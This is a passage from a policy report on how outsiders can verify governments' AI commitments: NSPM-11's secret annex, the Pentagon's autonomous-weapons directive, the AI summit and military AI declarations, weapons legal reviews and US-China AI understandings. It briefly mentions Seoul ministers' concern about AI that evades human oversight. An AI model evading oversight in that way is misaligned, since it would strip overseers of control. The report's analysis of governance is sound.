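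The official may have been describing what the military does in practice, and the statement could be true in that sense. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and she interprets the directive as not currently authorizing them. But she found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not deployed them. An ally that recorded "a human is always in the loop" as US policy would be mistaking a practice for a rule, and the military could change that practice without amending the directive.

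With some weapons, that change could be almost invisible. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The system's design and operating procedures impose this requirement, but the technology could work without it. If the military dropped the requirement, the drone would look the same in a satellite photograph or on a runway, so outsiders would need to see the procedures to detect the change, and they rarely do.

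The directive also does not cover some of the ways AI can influence an attack. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human may therefore fall outside it, even though the human might accept nearly every recommendation. NOTUS reported that troops used advanced AI models to help identify likely targets in the war with Iran. Tan argues that the Pentagon should clarify how its categories apply to both weapons and AI systems that plan and advise.

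### Who can read the hidden part

The public text of NSPM-11 does not list who will receive the annex. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, all in the executive branch. Those with tasks in the annex will presumably receive it. Nothing in the memorandum provides for sharing the annex with a court, a congressional committee or an ally.

Congress has more access to information about the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must:

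- tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons;
- report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
- notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists the recent waiver rule among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 defense act, along with a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. None of these laws mentions the annex to NSPM-11, but if the annex loosened the directive, the secretary would arguably have to report that as a change. If he issued the revised directive on September 3, he should have notified the committees by October 3. A few dozen legislators may therefore know whether the revised directive exists, while foreign governments do not.

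Gallego's letter shows what a legislator can ask without demanding a secret text. It contains six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including fire at targets that AI software recommends?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to exploit autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to foreign bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary will manipulate a weapon into harming troops or civilians?
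4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. Has it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often does it do so?
6. Who is working to prevent and respond to civilian harm from these systems?

Gallego asked for answers by June 26, two weeks after he wrote. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS before the deadline, and it is unclear whether he received any later. His questions did not mention the classified annex. The answer to the fifth question would be the easiest for an ally to check, because its own officials know whether anyone briefed them.

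Other senators tried to turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end an attack, and there would have to be fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

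In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology rather than trying to stop it. The bill also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, even though that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In July the text was still a committee draft.

If Congress passed such rules, foreign governments could rely on them more than on the directive, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive alone, but neither the directive nor a classified annex could lawfully override a statute. For similar reasons, Nguyen recommends that Congress legislate the main parts of NSPM-11, including the weapons rules once they are published. At least one bill in Congress, S. 4697, guards against quiet changes by defining the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI as the version "in effect on January 1, 2025", so later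 edits to the plan would not change the bill's meaning.

### Evidence about implementation

That 2022 plan has already given outsiders some evidence of what the Pentagon does in practice. In October 2026, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on how the Pentagon was following its own AI principles. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, wrote that officials acknowledged that some AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow the guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included software for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

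*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the lesser-known news site Bureaucracy Times, gives more detailed figures, which should be treated with some caution. It reports that GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks still incomplete in April 2026. About 55% were complete, against a Pentagon target of 76% for the fiscal year that had ended the previous September. Only three of the ten positions in the responsible AI office were filled. The Pentagon was also counting finished tasks without measuring whether they made its AI systems more trustworthy.

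If those figures are right, the Pentagon was behind on the targets in a published plan well before the NSPM-11 deadlines. This shows that signing a policy is poor evidence that it is being carried out, and that an auditor outside the executive branch can discover when it isn't. It does not show that the Pentagon breached any rule on autonomous weapons. GAO could tell the public how many tasks remained because the list of 64 was public. If it audited the annex, it might be able to publish little more than a general conclusion.

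### Continuity on paper, distrust in practice

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whom the Biden administration assigned in 2022 to update Directive 3000.09, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that its emphasis on accountable commanders in a human chain of command matches the Biden memorandum and what experts in both parties have long recommended. He expected the directive to be updated anyway and thought an update could make it easier for the public to understand.

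Others thought the change was much larger. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House also presents the memorandum as a break with an outdated document that "burdened" the adoption of AI.

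These readers disagree partly because they are looking at different things. Horowitz is right that both memoranda hold commanders and officials responsible for AI. But NSM-25 also specified safeguards, annual inventories of high-impact uses and protection for whistleblowers, while NSPM-11 leaves nearly all such detail to the governance policy. Neither side had that policy when it wrote, and its text could settle the disagreement. Horowitz's view will look sound if the policy restores most of the 2024 safeguards, and EPIC's will if the policy drops them.

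The two memoranda differ less on testing than Nguyen suggests. He writes that Biden's approach sent the testing of advanced AI models through a civilian standards institute, while Trump's brings testing in-house. Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, did give the institute a leading role in voluntary safety tests of commercial models before their release, but it explicitly left the evaluation of AI for national security use to the agencies that wanted to use it. Under either president, an outsider who wanted to know how a military AI system had performed would have depended on the agency concerned.

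Horowitz's more serious worry is about trust. He says the memorandum's "central credibility problem" is the gap between its words and what people believe about its implementation. In his view, the White House has acted throughout its time in office as though nothing constrains executive power, so its promise of accountability carries less weight than another administration's would. Publishing the annex would not do much to change this judgment, which is about the people carrying out the policy. Nguyen is more optimistic and describes speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but he too warns that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it".

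### Foreign AI policies as an intelligence target

NSPM-11 directs US intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technologies, their uses, and "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to US national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. The last two categories are broad enough that they might cover an ally's regulation of American companies as well as a rival's secret rules for its drones.

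The intelligence tasks in the public text of NSM-25 focused more on foreign threats to the American AI industry than on foreign governments' AI policies. US agencies may still have tracked those policies before 2026, since the annex could have covered them.

The US may therefore learn what other governments have not published while keeping its own annex secret. NSPM-11 also directs the State Department to plan how to share findings with allies "as appropriate", so some allies could know more about a rival's unpublished policy than about the US's. NSPM-11 gives governments that want to keep their rules from the US a reason to protect them more carefully, and they will presumably try to obtain the US annex in return.

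### What allies and rivals can establish

An ally can accept that the United States has ordered the annex and the new policies, issued the 2023 directive, and passed laws that require reports to Congress. As of December 2026, it should not assume that the directive has been revised or the annex completed, or treat the official's remark about a human in the loop as a rule. It also could not enforce NSPM-11 in court, because the memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights.

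The public texts support a narrow comparison. NSM-25 required more specific safeguards and more publication than NSPM-11 does. It also directed the State Department to promote the 2023 international declaration on military AI, which NSPM-11 does not mention. An analyst could also compare the 2023 directive with another army's published rules. If those rules require a person to approve every strike, they are stricter than the directive on that point. But the comparison should be dated, because Trump has ordered a replacement for the directive that may already be in force. Comparing the complete current policies is impossible because either the annex or a revised directive could change the result.

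Only partial verification is possible. GAO can check whether the Pentagon completes the tasks in its plans, and the committees can ask whether the secretary has reported a change or a waiver. An ally that hosts US forces can read these findings, and it also has bargaining power because, as Gallego warned, an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. The ally could insist on a briefing before autonomous weapons arrive and ask whether any secret exception applies on its territory. It would still have to take Washington's word for the answer, but the United States could lose a base if the answer proved false.

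A rival has no such leverage and would have to rely mostly on intelligence. The targeting records in the Senate bill would be better evidence of conduct than a stolen copy of the annex, because they would show how a weapon selected its targets. But they would be among the records the Pentagon is least likely to share with a rival, and the bill would not require it to do so.

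## AI summit declarations and the national policies behind them

Governments that cannot read the annex to NSPM-11 can still read the AI declarations they have endorsed with the United States. States have issued several such declarations at international summits since 2023. These are joint political statements, normally without legal force. The host publishes the text and a list of endorsers, so anyone can see which states endorsed it. Whether a state carries out the declaration then depends on its own policies.

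### Who endorsed the four general declarations

The first AI summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing with AI companies. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), this group consisted of ten countries and the EU, and did not include China.

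Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. China is not listed as a party to either document in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The signatories changed again at the Paris summit in February 2025. The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) names 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United Kingdom had hosted the first summit 15 months earlier.

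The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all the member states' delegations had voted for the Paris summit statement by February 6, four days before the summit opened. This is strong evidence that the EU endorsed the text. However, the notice classifies the statement as a non-binding instrument, and the statement does not commit any member state to a particular policy.

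The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted the most endorsements. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The total was lower when the summit closed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had "88 countries" in its headline but quoted the minister as counting 86 countries and two international organizations, so a tracker that copied the headline would have overcounted the countries by two.

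### What the governments promised to do

Some clauses in these texts describe acts that an outsider could check, some promise meetings and cooperation, and others state aims so vague that almost any conduct would be consistent with them.

| Summit | Acts an outsider could check, at least in part | Procedural promises | Vague aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Build national "risk-based policies", including tools for safety testing | Support a research network; meet again in 2024 | AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" |
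| Seoul, 2024 | Create or expand AI safety institutes; share test datasets; develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Coordinate safety research; report progress | Share the benefits of AI equitably |
| Paris, 2025 | Set up a platform for public-interest AI, observatories on energy and jobs, and a UN scientific panel | Start a UN dialogue on AI governance; follow up at later meetings | AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe |
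| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Continue cooperating; "take note" of voluntary charters and guides | AI that serves humanity |

Even the clauses that can be checked are weaker than they look in a table. The Bletchley countries agreed to build "respective" policies and recognized that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, but they did not promise to publish those policies. A government could therefore have met this commitment with a secret policy, or with one much looser than another country's.

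In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed two of the most concrete results of the Bletchley summit: its new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Neither is in the declaration. Anyone can check that the institute opened and the report came out. But the other 27 countries don't share Britain's credit for the institute just because they endorsed the declaration.

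The Seoul texts are more specific. The leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes or "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so a country without an institute could point to an existing regulator. The ministers planned to share, "as appropriate", datasets for testing AI models. If two institutes exchanged a dataset privately, a third government might not know that the promise had been kept.

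Only one of the Seoul clauses on government policy had a real deadline. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement, nine months later, does not mention thresholds. Governments may have exchanged proposals in confidence or dropped the idea, and the two published texts are consistent with either. Dropping it would not have broken a commitment, because the ministers had stated only an ambition.

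The ministers' promise to set up frameworks for managing risk is also limited to advanced models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out a model that an intelligence agency builds for itself. An outsider could find that a country has excellent rules for commercial AI and still learn nothing about the systems its government is most likely to keep secret.

An outsider could check several things in the Paris statement, but they mostly concern access to AI, energy and jobs. On the risks from advanced models, the signatories commend the two earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. An article from eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership, calls this a very weak recognition of AI safety, just short of ignoring it.

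The New Delhi declaration is weaker still. It describes nearly every initiative as voluntary or non-binding and never uses the word "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognizes a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that countries may adapt as they wish. A country that endorsed the declaration could ignore all of this without violating it.

The declaration with the most endorsers is therefore the least demanding, while the most demanding texts, from Seoul, have far fewer endorsers. Four summits are too few to show that having more endorsers causes a weaker text, especially since the hosts chose different themes and the US government changed between Seoul and Paris. But the number of endorsers is a poor measure of how much governments have agreed to do.

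### How to score a promise when the evidence is secret

Companies made their own safety pledges in Seoul. According to a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six firms had fully met their pledges, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Scoring governments is harder because they promised less and can classify the evidence. Research groups at the University of Toronto have the most developed method. They have graded the G7, a group of rich democracies, since 1996, and later added the G20 and BRICS groups of large economies.

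The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the method:

1. Analysts extract the commitments from a summit's published texts. Each must be a separate, precise and politically binding promise of future action, made collectively. Verbs such as "commit" and "pledge" qualify, "support" sometimes does, and "welcome" and "urge" do not.
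2. They select a set of priority commitments, judging them by ambition, timeliness and clarity.
3. They look for actions that each member has taken since the summit. They give priority to government press releases and news items, followed by material from international organizations and major news outlets.
4. They give each member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure.
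5. They average the scores. To turn an average into a percentage, they add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

The latest G7 study, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), assessed 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance across the seven countries and the EU was +0.61, or 80%, compared with 92% in the previous cycle. Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, but neither concerned safety. One was to sustain programs that help small businesses adopt AI, and the other was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both scored 88%.

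These percentages do not represent all G7 promises, because the researchers choose commitments partly for being clear and measurable. Governments may find vaguer promises easier to ignore. If the Toronto groups applied their method to the New Delhi declaration, they would select almost nothing from it to assess.

Under the manual's rules, a member gets −1 if an analyst has exhausted every source and found nothing that supports or contradicts compliance, the same score as a member that openly refused to comply. The report then lists the places the analyst searched. The manual acknowledges that incomplete information is likely to lower scores and that leaders may make some of their most important decisions entirely in private.

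Treating a government's silence as a sign that it has done little is reasonable for most G7 promises, because a government that has spent millions on fighting wildfires will normally say so. This works badly for military AI, because a government that has tightened its secret targeting rules may be just as silent as one that has not.

Suppose a state keeps all ten of its promises, but the evidence for two is classified. Under the Toronto rule it gets eight scores of +1 and two of −1, an average of +0.6, which converts to 80%. A state that kept eight promises and openly broke two would get the same score. If the analysts excluded the two promises with classified evidence, the first state would score 100%, a perfect record based on incomplete evidence. A range of 80% to 100% would be accurate and would distinguish the first state from the second.

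The method can also be too generous. Its scale of compliant actions starts with an official repeating the commitment in public, although the manual cautions that a single action rarely justifies a score. Analysts look first at what governments publish about themselves, which gives an advantage to governments that publish more. Independent researchers assign the scores, but much of the evidence is not independent, so the scores are only partly a form of verification. The manual also points out that the scores cannot show that a commitment caused an action, because the government may have been planning to act anyway.

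Recording a declaration in a database can give states even more undeserved credit. Digital Policy Alert logs the Seoul Declaration as an adopted "design requirement" for AI development, with 34 countries as "implementers". It lists 24 of them only because the EU signed. The declaration does not require anyone to design an AI system in any particular way, and an entry based on the signing ceremony is not evidence that anyone has implemented it.

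### What the military declarations ask states to disclose

States have negotiated separate declarations on military AI, a subject the general summits hardly addressed. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. By that November, 32 states had endorsed it, and Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports a total of 54 by March 2024.

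The declaration has ten measures, each beginning "States should". They cover legal compliance, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also say they will implement these measures and "release appropriate information" about how they do so. The declaration sets no date or format for this information, and each state decides what is appropriate, so a single press release might be enough.

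Under the full text of the declaration, military AI systems should be auditable by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Official US descriptions said only that the systems should be "auditable", so someone who hadn't read the full text could easily have expected outside scrutiny. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that this measure is not meant to let anyone outside a state's defense establishment conduct an audit. They are well placed to know, since both worked on these issues for the US military and Steene helped develop the declaration.

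AGORA's database entry for the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* makes the declaration sound stronger than it is. According to the entry's summary, the declaration "requires" states to ensure that military AI complies with international law and "mandates" oversight, transparency and rigorous testing. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no new legal obligations, which anyone using the database to compare it with a treaty or a national law would need to know.

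The other main series of military declarations comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, compares the three so far:

- In The Hague in 2023, more than 50 countries endorsed a "Call to Action", including the United States and China.
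- In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The United States did, but China did not. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject that also came up in its talks with Washington.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 85 countries attended but only 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" on the day. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

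Five more countries had endorsed the Spanish text by late February, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 in total. All three totals are correct for their dates. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that China had stayed out of both earlier texts, but RSIS, which treats each summit separately, is probably right that China endorsed the first.

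Dawn's report gives some reasons why few states endorsed the text. Attendees said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defense minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. A state that did not sign may therefore support testing and human responsibility for weapons but object to another clause, or to signing any joint text at the time.

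*REAIM Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more concrete than its predecessors. It encourages states to name an official to coordinate responsible military AI, which outsiders could check if the state published the appointment. It also invites states to keep audit trails and report incidents, which outsiders usually could not check. It asks states to share "appropriate information on national policies", oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, but only voluntarily and "where consistent with national security". Each state decides what its security allows, so a state that shares nothing may still be following the text.

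RSIS notes that the A Coruña text omits three of the five main recommendations made by a group of experts convened through the REAIM process: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. An outsider could have checked whether each of these existed. Governments kept the other two, which concern legal and ethical principles and national policies on human responsibility and are much harder to observe.

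States that want to disclose more can do so through the UN. Some have sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reviews national views, policies and good practices. These sources can help with comparisons, but states choose what to tell the UN, as they do with the public.

### Weapons reviews that outsiders never see

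The A Coruña text also calls on states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. Many states already have a binding duty to do this under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

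Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, or even to say that it has conducted one, and it does not create an international body to check. Few states have published their procedures, and fewer publish results.

Suppose a navy wants to buy an armed drone boat whose software recognizes enemy ships. Its lawyers find from test results that the software works well on the open sea but sometimes mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats near the coast. They approve the boat on condition that the navy never uses its automatic mode within 20 miles of land. The navy writes this limit into its orders and keeps the lawyers' report secret.

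That state has complied with Article 36, and the review has probably protected some fishermen. The state also has a good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who read the report would keep its patrol boats close to shore. But a foreign observer can see only a drone boat in a harbor, and would see the same thing if another navy bought that boat without a legal review. The lack of a published review is no evidence that a state broke the rule, and a state's assurance that it held a review is weak evidence that it complied.

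AI makes this harder because software can change after the review. An update might correct the mistakes near the coast or introduce new ones at sea. A careful state would have its lawyers review the weapon again after any change that could affect how it chooses targets. Outsiders would see neither the update nor the second review, so even a published report from the year of purchase might no longer describe the weapon accurately.

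Without exposing a weapon's weaknesses, states could publish which office conducts their legal reviews of weapons, at what stage of development, whether the lawyers can stop a purchase, and whether a software update triggers another review. They could also publish the number of reviews each year and how many led to a rejection or a restriction. Other states could then give a state credit for its procedure and compare it with their own. They still could not verify that the lawyers had properly reviewed a particular weapon, such as a drone boat, because the ministry that bought it would supply the figures.

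The A Coruña clause on sharing methods of legal review would allow this kind of comparison if states used it, but it does not mention sharing the results.

### Whether non-binding declarations are worth having

Critics who call these declarations empty are mostly right if an endorsement is supposed to show what a state does. The texts leave nearly every difficult decision to the endorsing state, including what to withhold when it has promised to disclose information. The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text but are listed as endorsing the New Delhi one, which commits them to almost nothing.

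Supporters argue that declarations can change what governments regard as normal. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, points out that the Bletchley summit was the first time a coalition including China had acknowledged the particular safety risks of the most advanced AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, credits Bletchley with taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence.

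The later texts are poor evidence that this became a lasting norm. In Seoul, ministers described severe risks in some detail, including AI that helps people make biological weapons or that evades human oversight. The Paris and New Delhi declarations mention neither. Individual governments may still take these risks seriously, but an observer would have to look for evidence of that in their laws and policies.

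The case for regular contact between officials is stronger. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes how the process brought AI safety institutes in several countries into a network. On the military side, the first meeting of states that had endorsed the Political Declaration drew 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups. Officials who meet regularly can ask each other about policies that neither government will publish, and they may notice when an answer changes. This helps only the governments that attend, and they still have to judge whether their counterparts are telling the truth.

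Citizens can also cite a declaration when they question their own government. The British government reported to Parliament on its work toward each of its objectives for Bletchley, which gave legislators a list to question it about. In the United States, a senator could ask the Pentagon what "appropriate information" it has released under the Political Declaration. The clause is vague, but if the answer were "nothing", the senator could publish it without revealing a secret. This pressure is much weaker in countries where legislators and journalists cannot safely criticize the military, so two governments that endorse the same declaration may face very different pressure to follow it.

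The refusals suggest that governments see some disadvantage in endorsing these texts. China rejected the whole Seoul blueprint mainly over its language on nuclear weapons, which it would have had little reason to do if the words meant nothing. Its refusal gave other states a specific subject to raise with Beijing but did not reveal what China's nuclear policy was.

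## US-China understandings on AI known from each side's own statements

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which requires almost nothing of them. They have also reached several bilateral understandings on AI, some of them more specific than the declaration. Neither government has published a jointly signed text of these understandings, so outsiders know them from each side's readouts and officials' later statements.

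When both governments publish a readout of a meeting, a reader can compare the two clause by clause. Points that both affirm are the firmest evidence of agreement, because each government has stated them publicly. A point that only one affirms may be true, but the other government has not accepted it in public. If both readouts omit a topic, the reader cannot tell whether the governments settled it in confidence, argued about it, or never discussed it.

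### The nuclear pledge of November 2024

Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". News reports at the time indicated that China's summary also included the nuclear pledge, so the two governments very probably agreed on that point.

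It is unclear why China accepted this pledge after objecting to the nuclear language in the Seoul blueprint earlier that year. China may have preferred to deal directly with Washington, or it may have found the pledge's wording more acceptable.

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the work that leads up to it, such as detecting an attack or identifying the attacker. The US framework that accompanied NSM-25, published three weeks before the Lima meeting, went further by barring agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The pledge does not replace that rule, which most likely lapsed in June 2026.

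The clearest breach of the pledge would be to connect warning sensors to missiles so that a computer could launch them without anyone deciding to. A harder case would be a president's peacetime order that a system should launch if it detects nuclear explosions at home and cannot reach the leadership. A person would have made that decision, but perhaps years in advance, about a situation nobody could foresee in detail. One government could call this human control and the other a breach, and they could not resolve the disagreement from the published text.

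A more likely problem is that AI influences the decision without making it. For example, a system might combine radar and satellite data and warn a leader that missiles are probably on the way, leaving her six minutes to respond. If she orders a launch, a human has made the decision and the pledge has been kept, even though she had no time to check whether the system was right.

Outsiders would have almost no chance of observing any of this, as with the human approval step in the Altius drone. An intelligence service might learn of a breach from an informant or an intercepted manual, but the public would probably learn of one only through a leak or a launch. The nuclear clause in the Senate committee's bill would give legislators a firmer basis for questioning American officials, but it would not help with China's half of the pledge.

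Both leaders may well keep the pledge anyway, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would take away their most important power. If so, the pledge itself does little to restrain them, though each may find it useful to hear the other make it.

### An AI dialogue that only Beijing announced

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet of May 17 lists results including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed imports of American poultry, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a press briefing that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

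At that point the dialogue was a Chinese claim that the White House had not denied. The fact sheet was mainly about trade, but it also covered Iran and North Korea. Washington may have left out the AI talks because it considered them too minor or tentative to announce, or because it understood the conversation differently from Beijing.

Later events supported Guo's account. In September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations, and within days both governments announced a dialogue. It would have been wrong to dismiss the May statement because Washington did not repeat it, but recording it as an agreement would have gone beyond the evidence, since the US might have agreed only in September. An accurate entry for May would have been "China reports an agreement to hold talks".

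### Matching statements in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. The White House published its fact sheet late on the last day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents, and they match almost word for word. In both, the purpose of the new dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Officials had probably negotiated the wording in advance, so the matching passages are stronger evidence than two summaries that merely cover the same subject.

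The remaining differences are small. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese ministry wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of it. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one, so a meeting in October would have met only the American timeline.

The two governments differ more noticeably on the forum's name, which Washington gave as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing as the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology. The Chinese list includes no such agreement, and Guo was still saying "AI" two days after its publication. The agreement on the term is therefore an American claim, which China's later usage tends to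 undermine.

Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", so US officials presumably use "superintelligence" to mean the same technology. Elsewhere, the word usually means AI far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way might think the incident channel covered very few systems, while the Chinese text could cover a fault in ordinary software. The governments probably mean much the same thing, but neither statement includes a definition.

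US officials also described an agenda that the Chinese summary omits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the preparations, said on November 10 that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent expected the talks to cover checks before a model's release and human authority over consequential decisions. China may have accepted these topics in private, but the public evidence shows only that Washington wanted to discuss them.

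The two governments also seem to want different outcomes from the dialogue. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that China wants a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its center. Both governments can sincerely support the talks while disagreeing about whether they should ever produce rules for other countries.

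Neither government has published who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side must do after an alert. The Chinese list describes the channel in one sentence. On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a short Chinese news item.

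### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed" on an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the sentence on AI only as Xi's own view. It did not mention an agreement on military AI or a session of the dialogue.

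Bessent gave a much stronger account in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of what the leaders had agreed:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
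- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are very different promises. The broadest version, about "any" military decision, would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which permits fully autonomous weapons, unless switching the weapon on counts as human involvement. In that case, the promise restricts very little. The version about launching major operations is compatible with the directive and probably with what every army does today, since generals do not let software decide whether to start an offensive.

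Bessent's account is also weaker evidence than the September statements because he gave it in an interview, and Xinhua's report contains no matching Chinese statement. Both accounts include support for human control of AI, but only the American one applies it specifically to military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

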